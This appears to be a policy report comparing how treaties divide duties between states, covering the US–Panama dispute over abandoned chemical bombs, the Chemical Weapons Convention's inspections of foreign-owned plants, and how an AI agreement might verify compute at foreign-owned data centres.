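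## San José Island, Panama: an abandoning state that disputed its duty

Japan accepted its duty to destroy the weapons, though it disputed what it owed to injured people. The United States did not accept a duty to destroy the seven gas bombs and one empty cylinder that its soldiers left on San José Island, off Panama's Pacific coast, in the 1940s. OPCW inspectors identified the eight items in 2002. American soldiers destroyed them in about 12 days in 2017, after Panama agreed to stop calling them abandoned.

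### The tests and the 2002 inspection

In 1943 the Allies wanted to know how gas would behave in jungle, in case they used it against Japanese troops on Pacific islands. According to the magazine Envío, Colonel Robert McLeod of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service searched the coasts of Central America, Peru and the Galápagos that October for uninhabited jungle close to American airfields. He rejected Coiba, a Panamanian prison island, because the convicts might have "complicated our problems", and chose San José. The tests ended in 1947. Panama's ambassador told an OPCW conference that Canada and Britain also conducted experiments there (Terán Sittón 2013, *Statement by Ambassador José Manuel Terán Sittón*).

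According to the US Army's own account (Holl, 2018, *2nd Chemical Battalion team destroys WWII munitions*), Panama raised the possible danger as early as 1978. Panama joined the Convention in 1998, when developers were becoming interested in the island. In 2001 a private company surveyed San José and found chemical munitions, some of them American. OPCW inspectors visited in 2002, and Panama declared eight items as abandoned chemical weapons.

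The most detailed public inventory is in Panama's later destruction plan, *Concept Plan for the Destruction of Eight Old Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2017). Six of the eight weapons were 1,000-pound bombs that probably held phosgene. A 500-pound bomb probably held cyanogen chloride, a gas that stops the body from using oxygen. The eighth was a cylinder so rusted that Panama and the Technical Secretariat considered it already destroyed. Most of the bombs still had fuzes, which made them dangerous to move regardless of the gas's condition.

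The dispute was about what duties followed from the bombs' US origin. Washington does not seem to have contested the origin itself. Holl writes that the bombs were verifiably of US origin, and a draft American law of 2016 described them the same way.

### The offer that Panama refused

Panama began asking the United States in 1999 to clean up San José, along with three firing ranges beside the Panama Canal. For about five years, Washington replied that the necessary technology did not exist. It then offered to train Panamanians to clear the island, provided Panama released the United States from liability, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Panama still waits for U.S. to dispose of toxic bombs* (2013).

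Panama's foreign minister, Harmodio Arias, rejected the U.S. cleanup plan in August 2004. He called it "good in part" but said that Panama would have had to take responsibility for any damage to the island (The Tico Times, *Panama Refuses U.S. Plan To Clean Pacific Island*, 2004). The American ambassador, Linda Watt, said the plan was the final offer.

Arias had good reasons to refuse, since Panamanians would have done the dangerous work and the release would have covered leaks from munitions not yet found. But refusing did not bring a better offer, and the bombs stayed in place for another 13 years. The delay put almost no burden on the United States but left Panama with the danger and with limits on tourism on the island.

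The Convention allows a state in Panama's position to take such a dispute to the Executive Council. In April 2013 Terán Sittón instead announced new talks with Washington and expressed confidence that "good faith will prevail". The next month Panama made a formal request through the OPCW, but the two governments describe the request differently. According to the Bend Bulletin's report, which draws on an interview with Panama's foreign minister, Panama asked the United States to remove the eight bombs. Holl's version sounds much more like a request for a favour, with Panama asking for assistance in assessing them.

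The timing helped Panama because by October 2013 the United States was pressing Syria, under threat of military action, to destroy its chemical weapons, which made unexploded American gas bombs in a friendly country embarrassing. Fernando Núñez Fábrega, by then Panama's foreign minister, said he had "a firm commitment" from Washington, but the Pentagon said only that it was reviewing the request. In November, Núñez Fábrega announced that the bombs would be buried in the New Mexico desert. The Pentagon replied that moving them to the United States was not an option, according to Nextgov's *Chemical Arms in Panama Won't Be Sent to U.S. for Disposal* (2013).

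AFP reported in *US destroys old chemical weapons left in Panama*, published by Viet Nam News, that a clean-up planned for 2013 never took place because the United States had not set aside money for it. US Army specialists examined the site in June 2014 and finished their assessment in January 2016.

### From "abandoned" to "old"

The American terms became public in July 2016, when Lenny Siegel, who ran an environmental group in California, published part of a draft defence bill in *Authority to destroy old chemical weapons in Panama* (Siegel, 2016). The bill would have let the Defense Department spend up to $30 million on destroying the eight munitions as an "ex gratia" act, meaning one the United States did not owe.

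Panama first had to change its declaration to the OPCW to call the munitions "old" rather than "abandoned". It also had to confirm in writing that it understood the United States had no legal obligation to destroy anything else left over from the tests, and no intention of doing so. This was narrower than the release demanded in 2004, since the bill did not mention claims for damage. Siegel still thought it conflicted with the Convention and could help the United States avoid its duties elsewhere.

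The change of one word mattered because a state must itself destroy old weapons on its territory. But a weapon can be both old and abandoned, as most of the Japanese shells in China are, and Part IV(B) of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex then applies the rules for abandoned weapons. Calling the bombs old was probably accurate, but it would not have relieved the United States of any duty unless Panama also withdrew the word "abandoned".

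The United States had one respectable legal argument for disputing its duty, which was that Panama had consented. American forces were on the island under a lease agreement signed in 1942, according to Newsroom Panama's *US chemical weapons in Panama destroyed* (2017). But permission to use an island is not obviously permission to leave live gas bombs on it, and the draft bill contained no claim that Panama had ever agreed to that. No public ruling by the OPCW settled the question.

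Panama conceded the dispute over how to label the weapons. In the plan it submitted in June 2017, it called them "old chemical weapons" throughout and described their destruction as a way to fulfil its own obligations. On 12 July, the Executive Council approved the inspection rules as an arrangement between the OPCW and Panama, to which the United States was not a party. The OPCW's *Modifications to the Arrangement with the Republic of Panama* (2017) later amended that arrangement.

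The two governments based their agreement on Article IV(12) of the Convention, according to Newsroom Panama's *US chemical weapons in Panama for removal*. Under that paragraph, members promise to cooperate with any other member that asks for help with methods of destruction. This promise applies equally to a country that had nothing to do with the weapons.

### Twelve days of work

In practice, the United States did most of what an abandoning state would have done. About 150 specialists, including American soldiers and explosives experts from Panama's national police, took part in destroying the bombs in September and October 2017. The crews waited for heavy rain, then used shaped charges, which focus a blast on one spot, to open the bombs where they lay. The gas escaped into the air, and the rain broke it down into dilute acids. The crews collected the metal fragments, which went to the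 United States for disposal.

Such a method would be unacceptable for the shells at Haerbaling, which Japan destroys in sealed steel chambers. The Technical Secretariat accepted Panama's view that the bombs could not be moved safely, and agreed that no previously approved technology would work on the island. Modelling suggested that the gas would not drift beyond the work area. Panama did not plan to test the soil afterwards because, it said, neither gas persists.

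Inspectors were on the island from 13 to 25 September. In October the OPCW (2017) reported that Panama had declared all eight weapons destroyed.

The cost is uncertain. A thread on a Panamanian internet forum, *US and Canadian chemical weapons and WMDs in Panama* (2017), gives an American budget of $13 million. The thread is weak evidence, although its figure is below the bill's ceiling of $30 million. If the figure is right, each of the seven bombs cost nearly $2 million, roughly 50 times Japan's average per weapon in China. Sending a task force to a remote island costs about the same for seven bombs as for several dozen.

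### How the case compares with Japan and China

| | Japan and China | United States and Panama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Japan accepted the duties of an abandoning state in 1999 | The United States accepted that the weapons were American but denied a duty to destroy them |
| Scale | 149,378 weapons destroyed by March 2026, with an unknown number left | Seven bombs and an empty cylinder |
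| Bargaining power of the territorial state | Strong: Japan needs China's agreement for sites, entry and new deadlines | Weak: the United States could leave the bombs where they were |
| From declaration to destruction | First declaration in 1997, first destruction in 2010, still unfinished | Inspected in 2002, all destroyed in 2017 |

Japan accepted responsibility but still took 13 years to destroy its first shell in China, only two years less than Panama had to wait. But Japan had to choose a technology and build plants for an enormous number of corroded shells. The Americans needed a little over three years from their first detailed survey in 2014 to the last detonation. If they had begun soon after the 2002 inspection, the bombs could have been gone by about 2006, so the dispute probably accounts for about 11 of the 15 years Panama waited.

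Accepting the duty matters more when someone finds another weapon. Japan's duty extends to later finds, whereas the American bill covered only eight named munitions. If someone found a ninth on San José, Panama would have to deal with it or ask the United States for another favour.

China and Panama had the same legal power to keep foreign crews out, but it was far more useful to China. Japan had publicly accepted a duty with a deadline, so a Chinese refusal could leave it in default. The United States had accepted no such duty, so Panama's refusal of the 2004 offer saved Washington the expense. China could also keep raising the shells in its relations with Japan and find dozens of governments to support it. Panama's best opportunity came from a crisis in Syria in which it had no part.

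### The other declared cases

According to the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025), four member states have reported abandoned chemical weapons on their own territory since the Convention took effect. Only Japan has reported leaving any in another country. At the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 weapons and Japan 153,665. No other territorial state has had an abandoning state's declaration to compare with its own.

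The OPCW gives that total without naming the four states. China and Germany are two of them. Panama is presumably still included because of its original declaration, although the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) lists the inspection on San José under old weapons. The fourth country's case is not publicly documented in any detail. The count was three in 2017, so Germany is probably the latest addition.

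Germany declared only three drums as abandoned, weighing about 300 kilograms in total. One contained diluted mustard gas and two contained chloropicrin, a choking agent. The OPCW's *Agreed Detailed Plan for the Verification of the Destruction of Chemical Weapons* (2024) scheduled them for incineration at Munster, in northern Germany, between October 2024 and February 2025. The plan is between Germany and the Secretariat, and it neither names an abandoning state nor gives one any task.

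In March 2025 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said that inspectors had made four visits connected with the German abandoned weapons and that the Secretariat was satisfied with the work there (OPCW, 2025). He did not say whether the last drum had been burned. Germany could manage without help because it has a plant at Munster that destroys its own old weapons. Crews expect to recover about 30,000 of these from a single pond nearby. With such a plant, Germany had little reason to start a diplomatic dispute over three more drums. Panama had no plant, so it needed help from the state it was accusing.

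### When the responsible state denies its role

The origin of the bombs was known, and the United States was a member of the Convention, but it would not accept the role of abandoning state. The Convention has clear rules for an abandoning state that accepts its role and for one that is unknown or outside the treaty, but it offered Panama only a dispute procedure with no time limit, against one of the OPCW's most powerful members.

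In such a case the duty falls back on the territorial state, as it also does under the US government's own reading of the Convention. The other state may still help, but it can choose when and how much to help, and what to ask for in return. Panama eventually got what it most needed, the removal of the bombs at American expense, but in return it gave up its claim that the United States had a duty to remove them.

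The inspectors could establish what the bombs were and who had made them, but the duty to pay also depended on a legal label that the United States had strong reason to resist once it knew the cost. To make a divided duty hold despite such resistance, drafters would have to settle who holds each role before there is anything to clean up, or let an outside body decide by a fixed date.

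## Foreign-owned chemical plants: the same treaty puts the duty on the host

If an American company owns a chemical plant in Malaysia, Malaysia declares it to the OPCW, passes the laws that bind the plant, and admits and escorts the inspectors. The United States takes no part in the inspection, and the procedure would be the same if the owner were Malaysian. This is the Convention's normal rule, and its rule for abandoned weapons is an exception.

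### Why the owner's nationality makes no difference

Article VI of the Convention requires each member to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes on its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII requires members to enforce this with criminal laws that apply to every person and company there. These duties depend on where a plant is, so applying them doesn't require tracing its shareholders.

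The home state still has some duties. Under Article VII, its criminal law must cover its own citizens wherever they are, so an American chemist who made nerve agent in Malaysia would also be breaking U.S. law. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that a government also may not help a company do anything the Convention forbids to states. These duties may deter serious crimes, but they do not involve the home state in routine inspections.

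The two governments share the work only if the facility belongs to a foreign state, such as a laboratory on a military base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, that state is then responsible to the inspectors, with the host's help. The OPCW notifies both governments at the same time, and both must have accepted the inspectors. This rule covers "facilities or areas of another State", which would not normally include a private company's plant. The text does not clearly settle whether it also covers a factory that belongs to a state-owned company.

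### From declaration to report

Suppose the Malaysian plant makes thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and dyes and also in making mustard gas. The Convention lists it on Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but could also help someone make weapons.

Malaysia must declare the plant if it made, processed or consumed more than one tonne of thiodiglycol in any of the past three years, or is expected to do so next year. It must report each year's activity within 90 days of the year's end, and the plans for the coming year at least 60 days before that year begins. If the company later plans extra production, Malaysia must report it at least five days before the work starts. The declaration gives the plant's owner or operator, address and capacity, along with the amounts involved and their purpose. Other members can ask the Technical Secretariat who runs the site,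 where it is and which chemicals it handles, but the information available to them does not include capacity or current quantities. The United States could therefore learn from such a request that Malaysia had declared the plant, but not how much it made.

The plant becomes subject to inspection above ten tonnes. Inspectors first visit within a year of the first declaration and assess the risk, including how easily the company could convert the plant to make weapons. The Secretariat uses that assessment to decide how often inspectors return, up to twice a year, and must keep the timing unpredictable. Malaysia and the OPCW normally conclude an agreement on procedures at the site within 90 days of the first inspection, and the company is not a party to it.

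For a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW must give Malaysia at least 48 hours' notice. The minimum is 120 hours for plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, and for other chemical plants that the Convention covers. Malaysia must acknowledge the notice within one hour. It must let the inspectors into the country immediately and help them reach the plant within 12 hours of arrival. Malaysia can reject an individual inspector only before the OPCW announces the inspection. The United States cannot veto inspectors for an American-owned plant in Malaysia.

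At the plant, staff brief the inspectors for no more than three hours. The inspection can then last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, or 24 hours at less sensitive plants. Inspectors look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, compare production with the declaration and check whether anyone has diverted chemicals to a forbidden use. They can examine records, interview employees and ask for photographs and samples, but they may not operate the plant. Malaysian officials can watch everything and object to questions they consider irrelevant. The inspectors can record any refusal to answer.

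The inspectors give Malaysia their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. They complete a final report within ten days, Malaysia can add comments, and the Director-General receives it within 30 days of the inspection. The confidential report also describes how well Malaysia cooperated. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks Malaysia to explain, and takes the matter to the Executive Council if the explanation does not resolve them. The procedure does not require the OPCW to contact the company's head office in America.

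### How the plant protects its trade secrets

The Convention limits what inspectors can see. At a Schedule 2 site they concentrate on the declared plant. If they ask to see other parts of the site, the agreement between Malaysia and the OPCW governs their access. If there is no agreement, the rules of managed access apply, which let the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden items are harmless.

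The plant's staff or Malaysian officials take the photographs and usually the samples too. Laboratories analyse the samples on site where possible, which reduces the chance of revealing a secret process to outsiders.

These protections belong to the host government, so a foreign owner has to rely on Malaysian officials to defend its secrets, although Malaysia may have a competing industry. The officials can also ask for copies of the data that inspectors collect about the plant, and can keep part of every sample. An owner that distrusts its host may worry more about the officials escorting the inspectors than about the inspectors. The Convention gives the home state no right to attend and protect the company's interests.

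### Scale and results

Inspectors completed 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that inspectors had carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 49 were at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants and 11 at facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals. The other 130 were at chemical plants that make none of the listed chemicals in declarable amounts but might be able to make weapons-related materials.

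China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, had received more than 540 of these inspections by March 2026, about a tenth of the world total. Shen told the Council that they had left no outstanding issues. This is China's own assessment, and inspectors may have found mistakes that were later resolved. Over the same years and with the same inspectorate, China has had a bitter dispute with Japan over the abandoned shells, but its relationship with the OPCW over its factories has been largely routine.

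Neither the OPCW nor Shen mentions an inspection that a foreign owner obstructed. The threats to the 2026 inspection plan that the Director-General listed in March of that year included poor security, rising travel costs and operational restrictions in several member states, but not foreign ownership. This is fairly weak evidence that such obstruction is rare, because inspection reports are confidential and the published figures do not separate foreign-owned plants from domestic ones. But multinational companies own chemical plants all over the world, so if they had often kept inspectors out, some government would probably have complained publicly by now.

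### Who pays

The OPCW pays for industry inspections. The host provides the team with transport, interpreters, working space and lodging, and the OPCW reimburses the host. The money comes from all members' annual contributions, so neither the owner nor the home state receives a bill for the visit. The host still pays the officials who collect the declarations, and the company loses some staff time.

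| Matter | Abandoned weapons | Foreign-owned chemical plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who declares | Both states | The host state |
| Who has the main duty | The abandoning state, which supplies everything needed for destruction | The host state, which regulates the plant and admits inspectors |
| What the other state does | The territorial state cooperates | The home state has no role in routine inspections |
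| Who pays for inspections | Probably the abandoning state | All members, through the OPCW |
| When the duty ends | When the weapons are destroyed | About three years after the plant last handles a declarable amount |

Sharing the cost of plant inspections seems sensible because a company making ink ingredients has done nothing wrong, and a government that had to pay for every inspection would have a reason to declare fewer plants. But it also makes inspections everywhere depend on a few large contributors. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing about €21 million of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

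Even a short pause late in the year can matter. In 2025, inspectors completed 46 of 200 industry inspections after the Council's October session. The plan for 2026 was 210, and the previous Director-General had warned in March that the OPCW might not complete them all.

### Why the Convention has two rules

The main difference is that Malaysia let the American company build its plant, whereas China never agreed to receive the shells. Consent also determines which of the Convention's rules apply to weapons left abroad.

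The host also benefits from the plant through taxes and jobs, and it can attach conditions to the licence. If the company refuses to admit inspectors, the government can fine it or close the plant, which gives the owner a strong reason to cooperate. China had no such power over the abandoned chemical shells, because the army that had owned them no longer existed. It needed money and technology, which only another government could be made to supply.

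Ignoring ownership is also practical, because a plant stays in one place while its owners can change. If the duty followed the owner, a merger or sale could suddenly move it from one government to another, and a joint venture with partners from several countries could leave their governments arguing over who should file the declaration.

### Where the host's duty may not be enough

Records at a foreign head office are the most obvious gap. Inspectors have a right to examine any records they consider relevant, but Malaysia can enforce that right only against people and papers within its reach. If the parent company keeps sales contracts or research files in America, Malaysia must ask the company for them or seek legal assistance from the US government. Article VII obliges members to give each other legal assistance in an appropriate form, but getting it could easily take longer than a 96-hour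 inspection.

This gap is tolerable for chemical plants. The Convention's definition of a plant includes the records of declared chemicals moving into, around and out of the site, so the most useful records should be on site. Inspectors can also look at the tanks and pipes and test their contents. A sample containing a nerve agent is strong evidence regardless of what is in the files in America. An inspector in a data centre would have much less physical evidence of what the machines had been used for.

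Some host states lack the laws they need to carry out this duty. The OPCW's 2025 paper covers 24 countries in and around the Middle East. Of the 22 that are members of the Convention, eight had incomplete legislation or none. Without a law, officials may be unable to make a company report what it produces. If the host does not declare a plant, it will not be on the list from which the OPCW selects sites to inspect. The OPCW helps governments draft legislation, but the home state has no duty to act in the host's place, even if its regulators know the company well.

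A host that profits from the plant may have the opposite problem, with enough power to enforce the rules but little wish to. It could accept a doubtful declaration or object to awkward questions to keep a large employer happy. The Convention reduces this risk by letting the Secretariat choose the site and the time, and by having inspectors report on the host's cooperation. Involving the home state might not help, because it may also profit from the company.

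Inspectors have few options if the government that controls a site fails to protect the evidence. In January 2026 they visited a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. The OPCW had advised the new Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but they were gone when the team arrived. Officials said the next day that the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Syria was not protecting a profitable company, since the cylinders were government property in a country recovering from war, and the authorities opened an investigation. But an inspector at a foreign-owned plant would also depend on the host government to protect the evidence.

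Under the Convention, a member that seriously suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection. A home state could request one if it learned that one of its companies was running an undeclared plant abroad, although it would be exposing its own company. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well one would work against an unwilling host.

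## Foreign-owned data centres: what the home state and the host state can each do

A chemical plant usually has one operator, but a large data centre can involve a property developer, an owner of the chips, a cloud operator and a customer, each from a different country. Governments would have to decide which company's country counts as the home state before they could divide duties between it and the host state.

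### The layers of a data centre

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, and which countries the data centres' owners and the chip vendors come from. Inspectors would also need to know who runs the machines day to day and who uses them, since neither has to be the owner.

| Layer | What it controls | State with the most direct authority |
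| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and electricity | Whether the site can run at all | Host state |
| Building | Entry, cooling and physical security | Host state |
| Chips | How much computing the site can do | Host state while the chips are there; the chip designer's state can refuse new supplies |
| Cloud operator | Software, customer accounts and logs | Operator's home state |
| Customer | Training code, data and the finished model | Customer's home state |

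In one case in Malaysia, these layers fell under three different states. *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (OECD, 2025) reports that Chinese engineers, barred by US export controls from buying the best chips at home, carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. Malaysia could have entered the building, and the United States could have refused to supply more chips, but only China had clear authority over the companies training the models.

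Leading American AI developers also rent most of their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Some data centres have several owners because the site's developer or outside investors hold a share.

Sometimes nobody outside a company knows who owns it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a complex ownership structure with possible ties to China. If an agreement placed duties on the owner's home state, Singapore and China could each say the other was responsible.

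### How much compute abroad American and Chinese firms run

Most AI compute is in the United States. Customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is there and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It does not match owners with locations, so we cannot work out from these figures how much American-owned compute is abroad.

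The best evidence on who operates data centres outside the United States is *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 775 existing and planned projects. It draws on a search of news articles, government announcements and industry reports for 193 countries. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 per cent.

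Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects, including sites in China, and these made up 5 per cent of the investment. Their projects abroad were mainly in South Asia and in African countries such as Ghana and Zambia, and few had a visible connection with AI. These figures probably understate China's role, because Chinese data are scarce and the survey ended in the third quarter of 2024. The survey also counts only operators, so a Chinese customer renting servers in Malaysia would not appear.

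Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment, so the American share of their sample could be between 48 and 84 per cent. If the same range holds for the 18 per cent of AI compute outside the United States and China, American companies run roughly 9 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute from sites in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. American-run compute abroad would then equal about 1.5 to 2.6 million of these chips. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that an agreement covering only domestic compute would miss a great deal.

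In many host states, foreign companies also run most of the data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the data centre clusters of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies. Of the 225 clusters, 132 had AI chips, and these were in 33 countries. Of these, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union and 57 elsewhere. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI clusters run by their own companies, although the count left out smaller local providers.

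The share of data centres abroad may grow. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, grid capacity, permits and political opposition are holding back construction in the United States, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

### What the host state can compel

The host state can send officials into the building, seize servers, revoke a licence or have the electricity cut off. It can also control what leaves the country. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting or transhipping American AI chips to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance (Szkutak, 2025, *Malaysia will require trade permits for U.S. AI chips*).

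A host can demand much more before it approves a project. Many governments now insist on full operational control of cloud services and sometimes on majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. Hosts can also turn a foreign company away. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) compared the locations of American and Chinese cloud data centres in October 2023 with trade flows, security ties and past conflicts. Countries hosted more cloud infrastructure from whichever power they imported more from, and much less from a power they had a history of conflict with, even after allowing for trade. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that host governments choose whom to depend on.

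These powers are better for stopping a computation than for finding out what it was. A seized server may hold only encrypted data, and the keys may be abroad. Cutting the power also stops the work of every other customer in the building. In December 2021 a brief accidental failure at one Amazon data centre in Virginia froze banking apps and halted work in warehouses across the eastern United States. A host would hesitate to cause such an outage deliberately, particularly if its own ministries or hospitals used the site.

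### What the home state can compel

International law recognises that a state may regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so the home state keeps authority over a company that runs data centres in another country. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can give American authorities access to data held by American companies, wherever the data centre is. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law probably has a similar effect. Both governments could also make their companies refuse service to customers under sanctions.

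The CLOUD Act would be only partly useful for an AI agreement. It covers obtaining data, so it could help investigators get a customer's files but would not let them halt a training run. The United States would need sanctions, export controls or a new law to do that. The Act also serves American investigators, so international inspectors would benefit only if the United States agreed to pass on what it obtained.

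Besides handing over files, cloud operators could keep records, verify what AI companies say about their use of compute, and enforce rules, under an earlier proposal that Richardson and colleagues take up. An operator knows who rents its chips and can close an account without disturbing other customers. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76 per cent of the world's compute in this way, adding the 54 per cent of capacity located on American soil to 48 per cent of the remaining 46. But claiming jurisdiction would give Washington less power than controlling the compute. They expect that it would have to negotiate with host governments, whose laws might conflict with its own. A company could easily face an American order to disclose records and a local order to keep them secret.

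Some host governments are trying to weaken the home state's control over foreign-owned data centres. Europeans worry that American companies could cut off their clients, and Lawfare describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google have responded with new "sovereign cloud" services. Earlier versions promised to store data in the region, and some promised local staff. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, the newer ones do increase domestic control but often only rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies. If a local partner held all the logs and encryption keys, an American order to the parent company would produce very few records, and the duty to supply them would have to fall on the host state.

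### American export controls at foreign sites

The United States regulates data centres abroad, mostly through their need for American chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a way to approve a foreign data centre as a "validated end user", which can receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Four US agencies review the application. They consider the site's network, its suppliers and whether the applicant agrees to on-site checks by American officials, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). They also look for assurances from the host government, which has to contact the Commerce and State Departments itself. US regulations list approved sites by name and location, and the sites must report on their operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

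This arrangement already divides duties. The host vouches for the site, the operator admits American officials, and the United States allows the chips to be shipped. The operator and the host accept these terms because they want the chips. The operator does not have to be American, so the United States may be neither the host nor the owner's home state. Its leverage comes from the chips being designed in America. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

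US regulations still included guidelines for approving foreign data centres in August 2026. These guidelines, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, require operators to meet standards for physical, cyber and personnel security, or to have a credible plan for doing so. A broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have capped chip imports for many countries and made data centre companies track and report their advanced chips worldwide, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The Trump administration stopped enforcing it but had not formally repealed it by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

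By February 2026 the US Commerce Department was reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), one condition is that the final recipient must screen its customers so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips remotely. A Chinese operator of a data centre in China may therefore have to vet its customers to satisfy an American rule.

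The controls also cover companies' operations abroad. In May 2026 the department reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the data centre is elsewhere. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* advises exporters to check who ultimately owns the buyer. Genuine data centre operators may keep using chips they already have, at least for now, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. This exception is sensible because shutting down a working data centre is much harder than refusing a shipment.

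Smuggling shows the limits of controlling chips at the point of sale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Some of the evidence came from comparing trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Under an AI agreement, declarations from both the home and host states could reveal similar discrepancies. Someone would have to investigate them, though, and Morrison Foerster expects in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* that more licensed trade will require more resources just to enforce licence conditions.

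### Data embassies

Luxembourg, by contrast, has given up some of its power as a host state. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases in a data centre there. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server room without Estonia's consent, so the room has protection similar to an embassy's.

The data embassy arrangement suits a government's own records, which Estonia wants to keep available if it is attacked or invaded. It would be a poor model for commercial AI data centres, because the host could no longer promise inspectors access. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to ensure that no data embassy could shield a large training cluster from inspection.

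### What inspectors would check

An AI agreement would need more intrusive checks than export controls do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre, where computers could check sensitive material without revealing it to the other side.

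*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility.

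A training run's duration is its number of operations divided by the cluster's working speed. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the main limit of 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily break that limit. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would pass it in under three hours. Inspectors who visited twice a year could miss hundreds of forbidden runs, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring.

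The table lists the main checks and the help that each would need if an American company ran a site in Malaysia.

| Check | Help from the host state | Help from the home state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips against a register | Entry and customs records | The company's purchase and transfer records |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Entry and electricity data | An order to let inspectors connect their equipment |
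| Reading workload records | Permission under local data laws | An order to disclose logs and customer accounts |
| Rerunning a sample of computations | A secure room, or permission to send data abroad | Code, data and models from the company or its customer |
| Using controls built into the chips | Entry for refitting older chips | Technical help from the chip designer |

Counting chips depends most on the host state. MIRI's draft would require each member to submit a register of the chips in its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors could then compare the serial numbers with those on the machines. They could do much of this without the parent company's help, but its purchase records might reveal chips that never reached the declared site.

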